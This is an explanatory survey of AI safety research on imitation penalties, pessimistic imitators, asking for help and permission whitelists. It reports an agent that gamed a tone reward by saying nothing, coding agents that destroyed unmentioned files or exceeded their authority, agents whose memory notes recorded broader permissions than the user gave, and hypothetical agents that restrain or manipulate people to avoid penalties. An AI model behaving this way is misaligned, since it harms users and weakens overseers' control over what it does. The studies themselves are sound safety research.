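The general argument treats each hypothesis about the person as a computer program and gives shorter programs a higher initial probability, which halves with every extra bit. For any hypothesis, there is another that makes the same predictions until some event that has never happened, and from then on predicts that the person will pursue maximum reward. If this change adds Δ bits to the program, the altered hypothesis starts with at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability of the original. No data can distinguish the two before the event happens. Once it happens, the imitator assigns at least that share of its probability to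 pursuing maximum reward, so an agent can switch to doing so with a total divergence from the imitator of at most Δ ln 2 nats. If Δ were 20, the total would be about 14 nats, however long the agent went on pursuing reward.

Almost the same device makes the pessimistic planner safe. In both cases, a hypothesis fits everything seen so far, but its predictions change when an unprecedented event occurs. The planner assumes the event may be a disaster and avoids it, whereas the penalised agent can use the event as an excuse.

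More training data helps very little. It leaves fewer simple events that have never happened, so the agent has to wait for a more complex one, which takes more bits to describe. But Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this with self-driving cars, which keep meeting new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

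To see whether anything similar happens in practice, they trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation and rewarded it when the student's replies had a positive tone. The language model Mixtral played the student and also served as the teacher's original policy. Each conversation had a fixed budget of either 10 or 20 nats. With 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the program that judged tone scored this as neutral, or 0.5. The teacher also changed the line spacing to fit in more empty replies. With 10 nats, it did much the same but less consistently.

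Most of the divergence from the original model came in the first few replies, because once both sides had fallen silent, the original model gave further silence a high probability. A limit of 10 nats allows behaviour to which the original model gives a probability of about 1 in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even 1 in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, the trained teacher exceeded the limit relative to real people, even though it stayed within it relative to the original model. When another language model compared the two teachers, it chose the original over the trained one in 85% of comparisons at 10 nats and 89% at 20.

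This supports part of the argument, since the agent found a simple behaviour that people would rarely show, silence, and incurred most of the penalty for it early. But silence is simple whether or not it earns reward, so the result doesn't establish that pursuing maximum reward is itself simple enough for a real imitator to treat as plausible, a limit that Cohen and colleagues acknowledge.

### Taking the lowest estimate

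The proposed fix is a more pessimistic imitator. It keeps a set of plausible models of the person and gives each action the lowest probability that any model gives it. Suppose three models remain, each predicting how the person will wash a plate.

| Method | Model A | Model B | Model C | Pessimistic imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hot water | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Cold water | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
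| Oven cleaner | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0 |

The last column adds up to 0.7, and the agent can ask for help with the remaining 0.3 probability. If the true model is in the set, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the person does. An agent that stays within a given budget of this imitator therefore also stays within that budget of the person. In the example, the agent can't use oven cleaner however large its budget, because one plausible model gives the person zero probability of using it. Cohen and colleagues sum up the new rule as "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

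The designers can make it as likely as they wish that the true model stays in the set forever by keeping less probable models too, but the agent then has to ask more often. An earlier theorem by Cohen, Hutter and Neel Nanda shows that the probability of asking still falls to zero over time. But nobody knows how to compute such an imitator for anything like a language model. Several separately trained networks might stand in for the set of plausible models, though Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, because all the networks might miss the same possibility. The ensemble experiments in the previous section suggest that they often would.

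Yoshua Bengio, a co-author of that paper, and other colleagues applied a similar idea directly to harm in 2024. For each action an agent proposes, a separate guard finds the plausible hypothesis that gives the highest probability of harm, and blocks the action if that probability exceeds a chosen limit. The real probability of harm can't be higher than this estimate if the true hypothesis is in the plausible set. However, one mistaken but plausible hypothesis is enough to block a good action. In a simulated game with slot machines that could explode, stricter limits led to fewer explosions and less reward. Unlike Cohen and Hutter's agent, the guard needs a definition of harm, but it can check the actions of an agent that somebody else built.

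### Asking when a situation is unfamiliar

An agent might also skip the set of hypotheses and ask for help whenever its situation is too far from anything it has asked about before. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, worked out when this is enough. At each of *T* steps, the agent sees a situation and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. Each action has a probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the product of these probabilities is the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe for all *T* steps. The agent's regret is the mentor's chance minus the agent's.

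Ordinary learning theory only requires the average error per step to go to zero, but here the total error must go to zero. An agent with a 1% risk of catastrophe at each step has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of surviving 1,000 steps. The agent also can't learn from its own catastrophes, so its only feedback is the mentor's answers.

The central assumption is called local generalisation. If the mentor would take a certain action in situation *x′*, then taking it in situation *x* is almost as safe as what the mentor would do in *x*. The difference in the probability of avoiding catastrophe is at most

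*L* × (distance between *x* and *x′*)

for some constant *L*. Even with this assumption, the general problem is hopeless. Plaut and colleagues imagine a range of situations divided into many small sections, with the safe action in each chosen independently. An agent that asks about only a vanishing share of its steps never asks about most sections, so it has to guess. Each wrong guess carries only a small risk, but the risks accumulate until catastrophe is almost certain, even when the mentor could have avoided it completely.

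The agent therefore also needs to know that the mentor's policy belongs to some class that isn't too flexible. If an adversary can choose every situation exactly, the proof needs a limit on flexibility so strict that even simple rules like "unsafe above a certain dose" exceed it. If the situations are somewhat random, a finite Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension is enough.

The method combines an ordinary learner with a check on distance. The learner asks the mentor at random from time to time, which keeps the number of mistakes low. Before following the learner's advice, the agent looks for the nearest earlier situation in which the mentor took the same action. If the distance is more than *ε*, it asks. A mistake can therefore cost at most *L* × *ε*, and the total cost is at most

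*L* × *ε* × (expected number of mistakes)

A smaller *ε* makes mistakes less severe but requires the agent to ask more questions, because it needs an earlier example near every situation it might meet. With *n* features, the number of examples needed to cover the space grows as 1/*ε*^*n*.

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, improved the bound on questions and extended the method to agents that also have to earn reward. They set *ε* to *T*^(−1/(*n*+1)). Up to constants and logarithms, the bounds on regret and on the share of steps on which the agent asks for help then both fall as *T*^(−1/(2*n*+2)). Halving these bounds takes a run 64 times as long with two features, and about 4 million times as long with 10. These are worst-case bounds, so a real agent might become independent much sooner, but they guarantee little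 for a robot whose world has thousands of features.

Earning reward is harder than avoiding catastrophe because the agent can't ignore untried actions. For example, one of two unmarked doors may lead to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent can't tell which is which without help. Most earlier theory assumes that the agent can recover from any error. Plaut and colleagues proved that any method guaranteed to avoid catastrophe in their sense also brings the average reward per step up to the mentor's, even if some errors are permanent and the agent never sees the same situation twice.

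All of this depends on the agent measuring how far its situation is from the nearest earlier example, though it doesn't need to know *L*. The measure must place situations close together only when they carry similar risks. Grams of ingredients would be a bad measure, because a poisoned burrito would be very close to a wholesome one. The 2024 paper suggests that an out-of-distribution detector could supply the distance, though such detectors still miss many unfamiliar cases.

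### What the trusted behaviour gets wrong

Many home cooks rinse raw chicken under the tap, which can spread bacteria around the kitchen. A robot that learned from them would treat this as familiar. A quantilizer would give rinsing up to 1/*q* times its usual probability if rinsing scored well. An agent penalised for departing from human behaviour could rinse chicken with almost no penalty, and one that asks a mentor for help would see the mentor do it and carry on. Cohen and Hutter's theorem only covers events that have never happened before, so it offers no protection once the mentor has rinsed a chicken.

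Cohen and colleagues only need demonstrators who can be relied on to avoid the particular outcome the designers fear, which is reasonable to ask if that outcome is the end of human control over the machine. Demonstrators are harder to rely on when the harm comes from doing ordinary things on a larger scale. People buy and sell shares every day without causing a crash, partly because each of them trades so little. An AI could place millions of orders, each much like one a person might place, and cause a crash that nobody would have expected from any single order.

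*Embedded Agency* raises the question of where trusted distributions come from, which the formal results do not answer. These results compare the agent with its mentor or demonstrators, so low regret does not show that the agent is safe if the mentor is likely to cause a catastrophe. Plaut and colleagues think that high-stakes uses of AI should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better not to use AI where no such mentor exists.

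## Permitting changes feature by feature and asking about the rest

If people can tell an agent which parts of the world it may change, it doesn't need a mentor to imitate. People rarely list every such part, so the agent needs a rule for the parts nobody has mentioned. In *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018) designed an agent that leaves those parts alone and asks about the few that matter.

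Their agent describes the world by features, such as its own position, whether a door is open and whether a carpet is clean. Some features are known to be free, so the agent may change them, and others are known to be locked, so it must never change them. The rest are unknown, and the agent treats them as locked until the user says otherwise. The free features therefore form a whitelist. Each permission covers one particular door or box, whereas Turner's whitelist covers kinds of change in objects.

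In the main example, a user asks a robot to turn off a switch as quickly as it safely can. The robot knows that it is allowed to change its own position and the switch, but the user hasn't mentioned the carpet, the boxes or the doors. The boxes may contain something fragile, and an open door may let the cat out. The robot can take four routes, listed here from best to worst.

| Route | Unknown features it changes |
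|---|---|
| 1. Across the carpet | Carpet |
| 2. Through the next room, moving box 1 | Box 1, door 2 |
| 3. Through the next room, moving box 2 | Box 2, door 2 |
| 4. Through the next room, walking around the boxes | Door 2 |

Every route changes something unknown, so the robot can't take any of them without asking first.

### Finding the best permitted policy

The agent has a complete model of what each action does and what reward it earns. It can therefore find the best policy that changes only free features by solving a linear program, a standard type of problem in which a computer maximises a weighted sum subject to linear conditions. The quantities to choose are occupancy measures. For each state *s* and action *a*, *x*(*s*, *a*) is the expected number of times the agent takes that action in that state. Later visits count for less, so with a discount factor *γ* of 0.9, a visit two steps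 after the start counts as 0.81. The agent maximises total reward,

sum over *s* and *a* of *x*(*s*, *a*) *r*(*s*, *a*)

where *r*(*s*, *a*) is the reward for taking action *a* in state *s*. For every state *s′*, the visits have to satisfy

sum over *a′* of *x*(*s′*, *a′*) = *γ* × [sum over *s* and *a* of *x*(*s*, *a*) *T*(*s′* | *s*, *a*)] + δ(*s′*, *s*₀)

Here *T*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) is the probability that action *a* leads from *s* to *s′*, and δ(*s′*, *s*₀) is 1 for the starting state *s*₀ and 0 for any other. This condition makes the visits add up, because the agent can be in a state only if it started there or arrived from somewhere. The safety condition is

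*x*(*s*, *a*) = 0

for every action in every state where a locked or unknown feature differs from its starting value. The solution gives the policy directly, since the agent takes each action in proportion to its *x*.

The safety condition is strict. If a door is locked or unknown, the agent may not open it, even to close it again immediately. The agent also may not take an action that has any chance of changing a forbidden feature.

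### Which questions could matter

Asking about every unknown feature would be tedious for the user. Zhang and colleagues call a feature relevant if the best policy would change it under at least one possible set of permissions. The building also has a third box and a third door, but no best route involves either, so the robot never needs to ask about them.

To find the relevant features, the robot first solves the linear program as if every unknown feature were free. It gets route 1, which makes the carpet relevant. It then locks the carpet and solves again, which gives route 2 and makes box 1 and door 2 relevant too. Locking the carpet and box 1 gives route 3 and makes box 2 relevant, and locking the carpet and both boxes gives route 4. These best policies are called dominating policies.

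Four relevant features can be locked in 16 possible combinations, but the robot only has to solve five of them. Route 1 changes only the carpet, so it remains the best route whenever the carpet is free, whatever else is locked. The fifth program locks the carpet and door 2 and has no solution, and locking more features can't produce one.

The search finds every dominating policy. Suppose a set of locked features includes some that are on the finished list of relevant features and some that aren't. The robot has already found the best policy with only the listed ones locked. That policy doesn't change the unlisted ones, or they would be on the list too, so it is also the best policy with the whole set locked. In the worst case, the number of programs to solve doubles with each relevant feature, but irrelevant features don't add to it.

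### One question to improve on a safe policy

The 2018 method assumes that the robot already has a safe policy and may interrupt the user once to look for a better one. It can ask about up to *k* features. With *k* = 2, it might ask about moving box 1 and moving box 2, and the user might allow the first and forbid the second.

Zhang and colleagues choose the question by its worst-case regret. Let *u*(*q*, *c*) be the value of the best policy open to the robot after it asks question *q*, if *c* is the set of features the user would allow it to change. The maximum regret of *q* is

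MR(*q*) = maximum over *q′* and *c* of [*u*(*q′*, *c*) − *u*(*q*, *c*)]

where *q′* is any other question about *k* features. The robot asks the question for which this maximum is smallest.

Zhang and colleagues' conference slides include a small example with three carpets, all unknown. The cost of reaching the switch depends on which carpets the robot crosses.

| Carpets crossed | Cost |
|---|---|
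| 1 and 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 10 |
| None | 20 |

Suppose the robot may ask about two carpets. If it asks about 1 and 2, the worst case is that both are locked and 3 is free. The robot then incurs a penalty of 20, when asking about carpet 3 would have reduced it to 10, so the regret is 10. If it asks about 1 and 3, the worst case is that 1 and 2 are free, and its penalty is 1 instead of 0. If it asks about 2 and 3, its penalty might be 20 instead of 0. Asking about 1 and 3 is therefore best. A greedy method that starts from the route with the lowest penalty asks about 1 and 2, and its regret could be ten times as high.

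This criterion ignores how likely each answer is. If the user would almost certainly forbid carpet 3, asking about carpets 1 and 2 would make more sense. When Zhang and colleagues gave every feature the same probability of being free and measured average regret instead, their method still beat the greedy one, except when that probability was close to 0 or 1.

To avoid checking every possible question, the robot finds the policy it would most regret missing for each question it does check. If another question covers none of that policy's features except ones the first question also covers, its maximum regret can't be lower, so the robot skips it. The search ends when the policies the robot would most regret missing involve no new features.

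The experiment ran 1,500 trials on a 6 by 6 grid with 10 carpets in random positions. The robot started in the bottom left corner and could move up, right or diagonally towards a switch in the top right. Crossing a carpet carried no penalty, while crossing each bare square carried a random penalty between 0 and 1, so the robot usually preferred carpets. The left column and top row were always bare, which guaranteed one safe route.

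The method always found a question with the lowest possible maximum regret. A brute-force search through all questions about relevant features did too, but it became much slower as *k* grew. The greedy method was faster than both. Its questions were equally good when *k* was small but got worse by comparison as *k* increased, until the robot could ask about nearly every carpet and the choice of question hardly mattered. The advantage over greedy and random questions was largest when all 10 carpets were relevant and the robot could ask about four.

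In a world much larger than this grid of 36 squares, the robot would have to use approximate methods. Using them to choose a question doesn't make the robot less safe, because it still treats everything the user hasn't freed as locked when it computes the policy it will carry out. A badly chosen question only wastes the user's time. Approximating the final policy is riskier, and Zhang and colleagues warn that approximate methods may not guarantee safety.

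In another version, the user could let the robot open a door on condition that it was closed by the end. The greedy method used both parts of its question on door 2, asking whether the door was locked and whether the robot would have to close it again. The minimax method asked about door 2 and the carpet. Closing a door takes only one extra step, so knowing about the carpet is more useful.

### Starting without a safe policy

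The 2018 method can't be used if every route to the goal changes something unknown. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2020) addressed this case in *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*. The robot could always stay safe by standing still, so they required it to reach the goal. The robot asks about one feature at a time until it either finds a safe policy or proves that none exists and tells the user it can't do the task safely. It has an estimate of how likely each feature is to be free, and it tries to ask as few questions as possible on average.

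Suppose two routes lead to the switch. The upper route changes features 1 and 2, and the lower route changes features 1 and 3. Feature 1 is free with probability 0.5, and features 2 and 3 are each free with probability 0.6.

The best order starts with feature 1. If it is locked, both routes are closed and the robot can stop after one question. If it is free, the robot asks about feature 2. With probability 0.6, feature 2 is free and the upper route is safe, which makes two questions. Otherwise the robot also has to ask about feature 3. The average is

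0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 3) = 0.5 + 1.2 = 1.7

An obvious heuristic is to pick the route most likely to be safe and ask first about the feature on it that is most likely to be free. Both routes have a probability of 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, so the robot might pick the upper one and ask about feature 2. If feature 2 is free, a question about feature 1 settles the matter either way. If it is locked, the robot turns to the lower route and asks about feature 3. When that is locked too, it can stop after two questions, but when it is free, it still has to ask about feature 1. The average is

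0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × (0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 3) = 1.2 + 1.04 = 2.24

The heuristic does worse because it selects questions based on the value of a "yes" and doesn't account for how much a "no" can rule out. Feature 1 is on both routes, so a single "no" about it rules out both and ends the search.

Zhang and colleagues' own method gives credit for both kinds of progress. To prove that a safe policy exists, the robot needs at least one free feature in every minimal set of features that would block all routes if locked. Here those sets are {1} and {2, 3}. To prove that no safe policy exists, it needs at least one locked feature on every route, and the routes are {1, 2} and {1, 3}. The score of a question is

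P(free) × share of blocking sets that contain the feature + P(locked) × share of routes that contain it

Feature 1 scores 0.5 × 1/2 + 0.5 × 2/2 = 0.75. Features 2 and 3 each score 0.6 × 1/2 + 0.4 × 1/2 = 0.5, so the robot correctly starts with feature 1.

This score can also lead to a poor order of questions. Suppose feature 1 is free with probability 0.9 and the others with probability 0.1. Under this score, the robot asks about feature 1 first and needs 2.71 questions on average. There is probably no safe route, and the quickest way to prove that is to start with features 2 and 3, which takes 2.09 questions on average. A second score, based on an estimate of how many more questions the robot would need after each answer, gives this better order.

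In tests on 6 by 6 grids with 10, 12 or 14 carpets, both scores came close to the lowest possible average number of questions and beat the simpler heuristics. The second came slightly closer but took slightly longer to compute. Finding the exact best order is much slower because each relevant feature can be free, locked or unknown, which gives 3¹⁴, or about 4.8 million, combinations for 14 features. The exact method took about 41 seconds per question at that size and was too slow for a 10 by 10 grid with 40 carpets. On that larger grid, the comparison was instead with an oracle that was given all the answers in advance and asked only the questions needed to prove the result. The second score again came closest.

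### What the guarantee rests on

The methods in both papers guarantee that the agent won't change anything without permission, but only if its model of the world is complete and correct. If the model has no feature for scratches on the floor, a robot with permission to move a box will drag it across a wooden floor without asking whether scratches are acceptable. If the model wrongly predicts that a heavy robot can roll past a shelf without shaking it, a policy that knocks a vase off the shelf can be classified as safe.

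The user also has to understand the features and read the question before approving it. Asking about a door is easy, but a neural network may represent a room as thousands of unnamed numbers. In *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020) wrote that how to phrase such questions in terms people can interpret was "largely an open problem".

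Zhang and colleagues also assume that the answer about one feature has no bearing on another. A user might not mind an open inside door or an open front door, but mind both being open because the cat could get out. A robot that gets permission for each door separately could open both. The assumption can also lead to unnecessary questions, because a refusal about one carpet doesn't lower the robot's estimate of the chance that the user will allow changes to the next. Zhang and colleagues suggest asking only once about features that are sure to have the same answer, such as a set of boxes.

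Finally, the method assumes that only the agent changes the world. The safety condition compares each state with the starting state, regardless of who or what caused the difference. If a resident might open a locked door, the robot must prevent this or it has no permitted policy. Random accidents cause a similar problem, because the condition allows no chance of them. For that case, Zhang and colleagues propose allowing a small expected number of visits to forbidden states.

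### Learning from the answers

If similar situations carry similar risks, one answer can settle many cases. *Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback* (Bennett, Misra and Kallus, 2022) presents SABRE, an algorithm that learns a general rule for which actions are safe. A cleaning robot, for example, might need to learn not to roll over electric cables. Between runs, SABRE shows a person situations it has already met and asks whether particular actions there would be safe. Like the learners that wait for every hypothesis to agree, it takes an action only if all its remaining candidate rules allow it.

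SABRE uses policies it knows to be safe to visit places where its candidate rules disagree, and asks about those. It might therefore learn faster than an agent that asked only when it happened to be unsure. In a small simulation, it reached nearly the highest possible reward without taking an unsafe action, and needed answers for about 0.2% of the state-action pairs it met. Its guarantee holds only if the true rule is among the candidates and at least one policy, such as not moving, is known to be safe from the start. Unlike Zhang and colleagues' agents, SABRE doesn't need a model of the world in advance.

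Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022) argued in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* that an agent is often too strict if it gives up when it can't avoid side effects. If avoiding a rug makes a delivery take ten times as long, the owner may prefer some dirt on the rug. Their agent learns a penalty for side effects from human feedback, then minimises that penalty without letting its performance on the main task fall by more than a set amount. In a simulated box-pushing task, it learned from the fewest examples when a person watched and corrected its actions. Having a person approve or reject actions one at a time also worked well, after about 500 answers.

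This approach reverses the default, because a change carries no penalty until feedback adds one. Saisubramanian and colleagues therefore recommend it for side effects that are unwelcome but not dangerous. They also found that the agent learned less well when its description of the world left out the type of floor, because it couldn't tell a rug from bare boards.

### Language-model agents that ask first

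Most instructions to a language-model agent specify what to do but not what to leave alone. In an example from *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026), four coding agents were given the same request to tidy up a project, and three destroyed an old configuration file. Those three treated the unmentioned file as free to change, whereas Zhang and colleagues' robot would have treated it as locked.

Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, measured how often coding agents change the wrong thing or go further than necessary. They took 69 maintenance tasks, such as deleting an old branch of a code repository, and worded each in 32 ways that varied how clearly the instruction stated the action, the target and the possible damage. Across five combinations of agent and model, the agents made one of these mistakes in between 55.8% and 67.8% of the runs in which they acted. They were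 hardly any less likely to act when there were signs that a mistake would affect a shared or live system. The usual confirmation prompts were switched off during the test, so the agents had to decide when to stop.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, found that agents exceeded their authority less often when they consulted the user. They ran agents on 286 tasks based on real cases, with a simulated user who answered if the agent asked. The agents did something they had no authority to do in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. The rate was 14.0% when they consulted the user before finishing and 21.6% when they didn't. This doesn't prove that asking prevented violations, because the agents may have asked more often in tasks where they were less likely to overstep anyway.

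Agents also ask less often than their own judgements suggest they should. In *DelegationBench*, Pochampally (2026) showed ten models a proposed action, such as permanently deleting a file, and let them choose whether to act, ask permission, request a missing fact or refuse. The models then received the same situations as tasks to carry out with simulated tools. All ten asked less often when carrying out the tasks, and for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite the rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. The cause of the drop is unclear because the two settings differed in several ways, including whether the model saw the proposed action and whether the prompt mentioned permission.

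Three of the models also took a test in which a written policy settled whether they should act or ask, and scored between 97.3% and 100%. This suggests that models can follow a clear whitelist if somebody writes one. When an agent asked a simple permission question and was told "yes", it went ahead 97.5% of the time. It did so less reliably when the question also offered alternatives or asked about timing, which a plain "yes" doesn't answer.

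Some designs specify when the agent should ask. The prompt in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) requires the agent to rate, from 0 to 1, how much the user's request leaves open, and to ask for clarification if the rating reaches a threshold. *The Oversight Game* (2025) penalizes each question. In its example, a user hosting a party wants guests to be able to open a smart lock from 8 p.m. but doesn't say until when. If the agent guesses, it runs a 75% risk of a violation with a 40-point penalty, an expected loss of 30 points. Under the best policy, the agent asks which guests to admit and when their access should end, for a total penalty of 6 points, and handles everything else alone.

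An agent may also read too much into the answer. In Zhang and colleagues' design, a "yes" lets the robot change only the features it asked about. Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Trap*, tested language-model agents that write notes for later sessions. During a minor task, such as deleting an outdated to-do file, the user told the agent that it needn't keep asking. Of 599 notes the agents wrote afterwards, 93% recorded a broader permission than the user had given. One agent ended its note with "Just proceed" after writing that the user doesn't want to confirm actions such as deletions.

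Liang and colleagues then gave the agents high-stakes tasks, such as changing where a company sends its payments. Without notes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 acted without the necessary check in less than 1% of runs. With notes, they did so in 35% to 81% of runs, depending on the model and the type of task. The agents also stretched permissions when they had raw transcripts of the earlier conversations, which contained the user's exact words. They skipped the check in 10% to 60% of those runs, so more careful notes would not fully solve the problem.

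## Permitting kinds of change in objects

Zhang and colleagues' robot needs separate permission for each door and each carpet. Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout, proposed a broader kind of permission in *Worrying about the Vase* (June 2018). For example, permission to turn dirty plates into clean ones covers any dirty plate the robot comes across. The agent learns a short list of permitted changes and incurs a penalty for causing any other.

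The vase in the title comes from a standard example, in which a robot earns reward only for moving a box across a room and knocks over a vase of water on the way. Turner's agent keeps its ordinary reward *R* but subtracts a penalty that depends on how the world differs before and after an action:

new reward = *R*(*s*, *a*, *s′*) − Penalty(*s*, *s′*)

Here action *a* takes the world from state *s* to state *s′*. Nothing else about the agent has to change, so the method works with most ways of training an agent by reward.

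### The price of a broken vase

The agent divides what it perceives into objects and keeps a probability distribution for each object over classes such as "vase", "shards" and "plate". When the agent's beliefs about an object change, some probability moves from one class to another. The penalty is proportional to the amount of probability that moves in ways that the whitelist does not permit.

Suppose the robot assigns an object on a shelf a 95% probability of being a vase and a 5% probability of being shards. The robot then bumps the shelf, and the probabilities become 5% and 95%. A probability of 0.9 has moved from "vase" to "shards", a change that is not on the whitelist. If the designer has set the penalty at 10 points for a complete change of class, the robot loses 9 points. It would lose half a point if the bump only lowered its confidence in the vase from 95% to 90%.

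With more classes, the agent also needs a rule for matching losses with gains. Suppose an object is equally likely to be a vase or a dirty plate, and after an accident it is equally likely to be shards or a clean plate. If the dirty plate became the clean one, only the vase's probability of 0.5 counts against the agent. If the vase became the clean plate and the dirty plate became shards, the full 1.0 counts. The first interpretation is more sensible here, but an agent that always picks the interpretation with the smallest penalty will sometimes fail to penalize real damage.

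Because the penalty depends on the robot's beliefs, the robot can also be penalized for learning something. If it opens a box that it expects to contain a vase and finds shards, its beliefs shift as they did at the shelf, and it loses 9 points even though somebody else broke the vase. The alignment researcher Abram Demski pointed out in a comment that this could give an agent a reason to learn as little as possible. Turner had also noticed this, but considered it part of the separate problem of how to make agents want accurate beliefs at all.

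Demski also suspected that an agent might avoid the penalty for breaking a vase if it already knew it would break it, because it would learn nothing new from the breakage. Turner replied that the agent compares what it thinks the object is at one moment with what it thinks the object is at the next, regardless of what it expected to happen. A planned breakage therefore carries the same penalty as an accidental one.

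Cameras and classifiers make random errors, so the agent reduces the penalty for shifts that are probably noise. Turner pointed out that this creates a loophole. If the robot damages something so slowly that the 0.9 shift is spread over 100 observations, each shift is only 0.009, which may look like noise. He thought a more advanced agent would perceive the world well enough not to need the correction.

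### What goes on the list

People show the agent recordings of acceptable changes, and the agent adds each change it sees to the list. In one of Turner's examples, an agent with a can of blue spray paint has to find the shortest path made of blue tiles. An ordinary agent may learn to paint red tiles blue. The whitelisted agent is penalized for this unless somebody has shown it that red tiles may become blue.

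Each entry on the whitelist permits a change in one direction only. The list can include "shards to vase" without "vase to shards", so that breaking a vase is penalized but mending one is not. Cruder measures of impact, such as the total distance that particles move, do not distinguish between the two.

The list also permits chains of changes. If *a* may become *b*, and *b* may become *c*, the agent can turn *a* into *c* without penalty by going through *b*. Turner thought this was right in principle, since anyone who accepts both steps should accept the result. But suppose the recordings show people wearing new shirts until they are old, and cutting up old shirts for rags. A robot that needs rags could put a new shirt through the washing machine 50 times and then cut it up. Both changes are on the list, but the list leaves out the years of use that made people willing to cut up the old shirts.

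One reader noted that a chain is only useful if the agent can carry out each step with reasonable effort. The reader also worried about how the list would generalise. Allowing a robot to repaint tiles in any of five colours would require recordings of 20 different changes. An agent that filled in the missing ones might be dangerous at a road junction, where turning a red light green may be safe at one moment and not at another. Turner accepted that the list probably wouldn't generalise well in such cases.

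He also sketched a version without fixed classes. A neural network represents each object as a point *z*, a list of numbers arranged so that similar objects are close together. For every change people demonstrate, the agent records where the object started and where it ended up. It then scores a new change, from *z*₁ to *z*₂, by its distance from the most similar recorded change:

dissimilarity(*z*₁, *z*₂) = min over recorded changes of [*d*(*z*₁, *z*_start) + *d*(*z*₂, *z*_end)]

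where *d* is straight-line distance. Suppose the network describes objects by two numbers, dirt and damage, and the only recorded change takes a plate from (8, 0) to (0, 0). Cleaning a slightly dented pan, from (7, 1) to (0, 1), scores about 2.4. Smashing the dirty plate, from (8, 0) to (8, 9), scores about 12. The robot can therefore wash pans at a small cost even though nobody has shown it one.

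If the agent applies the formula at every moment, the total score depends on how many steps a change takes. When the dirt on a plate falls from 8 to 6, then to 4, 2 and 0, each step scores 6, for a total of 24, but the same wash in a single step scores 0. To avoid this, the recordings would have to include half-washed plates, or the agent would have to compare objects only at the start and end of a job. Turner was also unsure whether distances in a learned representation would match people's sense of which changes are similar.

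### One hundred small rooms

Turner tested the version with classes in 100 randomly generated grid worlds, none larger than 5 by 5 squares. The agent earned reward for reaching a goal square quickly, and the reward did not depend on the objects in the way. A simulated classifier gave each object's true class a probability of about 80%, with varying amounts of random noise. Turner compared the agent with an ordinary Q-learning agent, which learns by trial and error how much reward each action leads to in the long run.

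The ordinary agent broke more than 80 vases. TurnTrout reports that, at reasonable levels of noise, the agent with a whitelist finished all 100 levels without side effects. With more noise it still broke almost nothing, but it erred on the side of doing too little and failed to finish up to 10 of the levels.

The test supplied classes that already distinguished a whole vase from a broken one, which removed an important difficulty. Turner said he deliberately assumed helpful classes to see which problems would remain. The method assumes that the world divides into distinct objects on a single level, so the agent doesn't have to track a forest, a tree and its bark at once. It also assumes that nearly all serious side effects eventually change the class of some object, and that the classes stay the same. An agent that comes to see a floor as a collection of tiles might no longer count pulling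 them up as a change.

### When somebody else drops a glass

The penalty applies to any unlisted change the agent perceives, whoever caused it. Turner calls an agent clingy if it prevents other people's changes as well as its own. Suppose the residents of a house break one glass a week. At 9 points each, the robot loses 468 points a year. If it locks the glasses in a cupboard, they remain glasses, so it loses nothing. Turner warned that a powerful agent might put every object it cared about into protective storage and then do its task. Demski went further and imagined an agent spreading safeguards across the reachable universe.

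Other penalties have the same flaw. *Measuring and avoiding side effects using relative reachability* (2018) notes that some of them give an agent a reason to prevent every irreversible change, including changes other agents make.

Turner's first reply was that clinginess might not matter if the agent's goals were nearly right and the penalty was a suitable size. This isn't very reassuring, because a designer who could count on nearly right goals would have less need for a whitelist. Clinginess also undermines one of the method's main attractions. Turner wrote that an incomplete list leads to missed opportunities rather than unsafe behaviour, but a clingy agent has a reason to stop people from causing any change that the list omits.

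A better reply is to use an inaction baseline, meaning what would have happened had the agent done nothing. The agent works out how often each kind of change would have occurred anyway and incurs a penalty only for the excess. If the residents would have broken 52 glasses this year without a robot, there is no penalty for the first 52.

But the robot's presence changes how people behave. Suppose it moves a vase while dusting, and a resident notices the vase for the first time in years, decides it is ugly and smashes it. The vase would have survived without the robot, so the breakage counts against the robot, which gives it a reason to keep residents away from the things it moves. As Turner put it, people want to be free to respond to what the agent does, and a baseline without the agent doesn't allow for that. The agent would also have to predict what its replacement would do, because if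 a new robot did nothing at all, its owners would probably decide that it was faulty and try a different one.

Two weeks after the first post, Turner proposed comparing the options one step at a time. At each step the agent simulates what would follow from its next action, and what would follow if it stopped just before taking it. It is penalised for any side effect that appears only in the first simulation and that also happens under its full plan. The second condition matters when, for example, the robot knocks a vase off a table and catches it. The vase would have broken if the robot had stopped halfway, but it didn't stop, so there is nothing to penalise. By the time the resident decides to smash the ugly vase, the robot has already moved it in both simulations, so the robot is no longer penalised for the resident's decision.

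This scheme lets the agent avoid penalties by getting people to do the damage, for example by threatening a resident until she smashes the vase herself. Turner concluded that there may be a basic trade-off, because an agent held responsible for everything people do in response to it has a reason to restrain them, while one held responsible for none of it has a reason to manipulate them. He doubted that any formula could separate threats from ordinary influence without a judgement about which kinds of influence are acceptable. The scheme also requires the agent to identify everyone around it and predict their actions perfectly.

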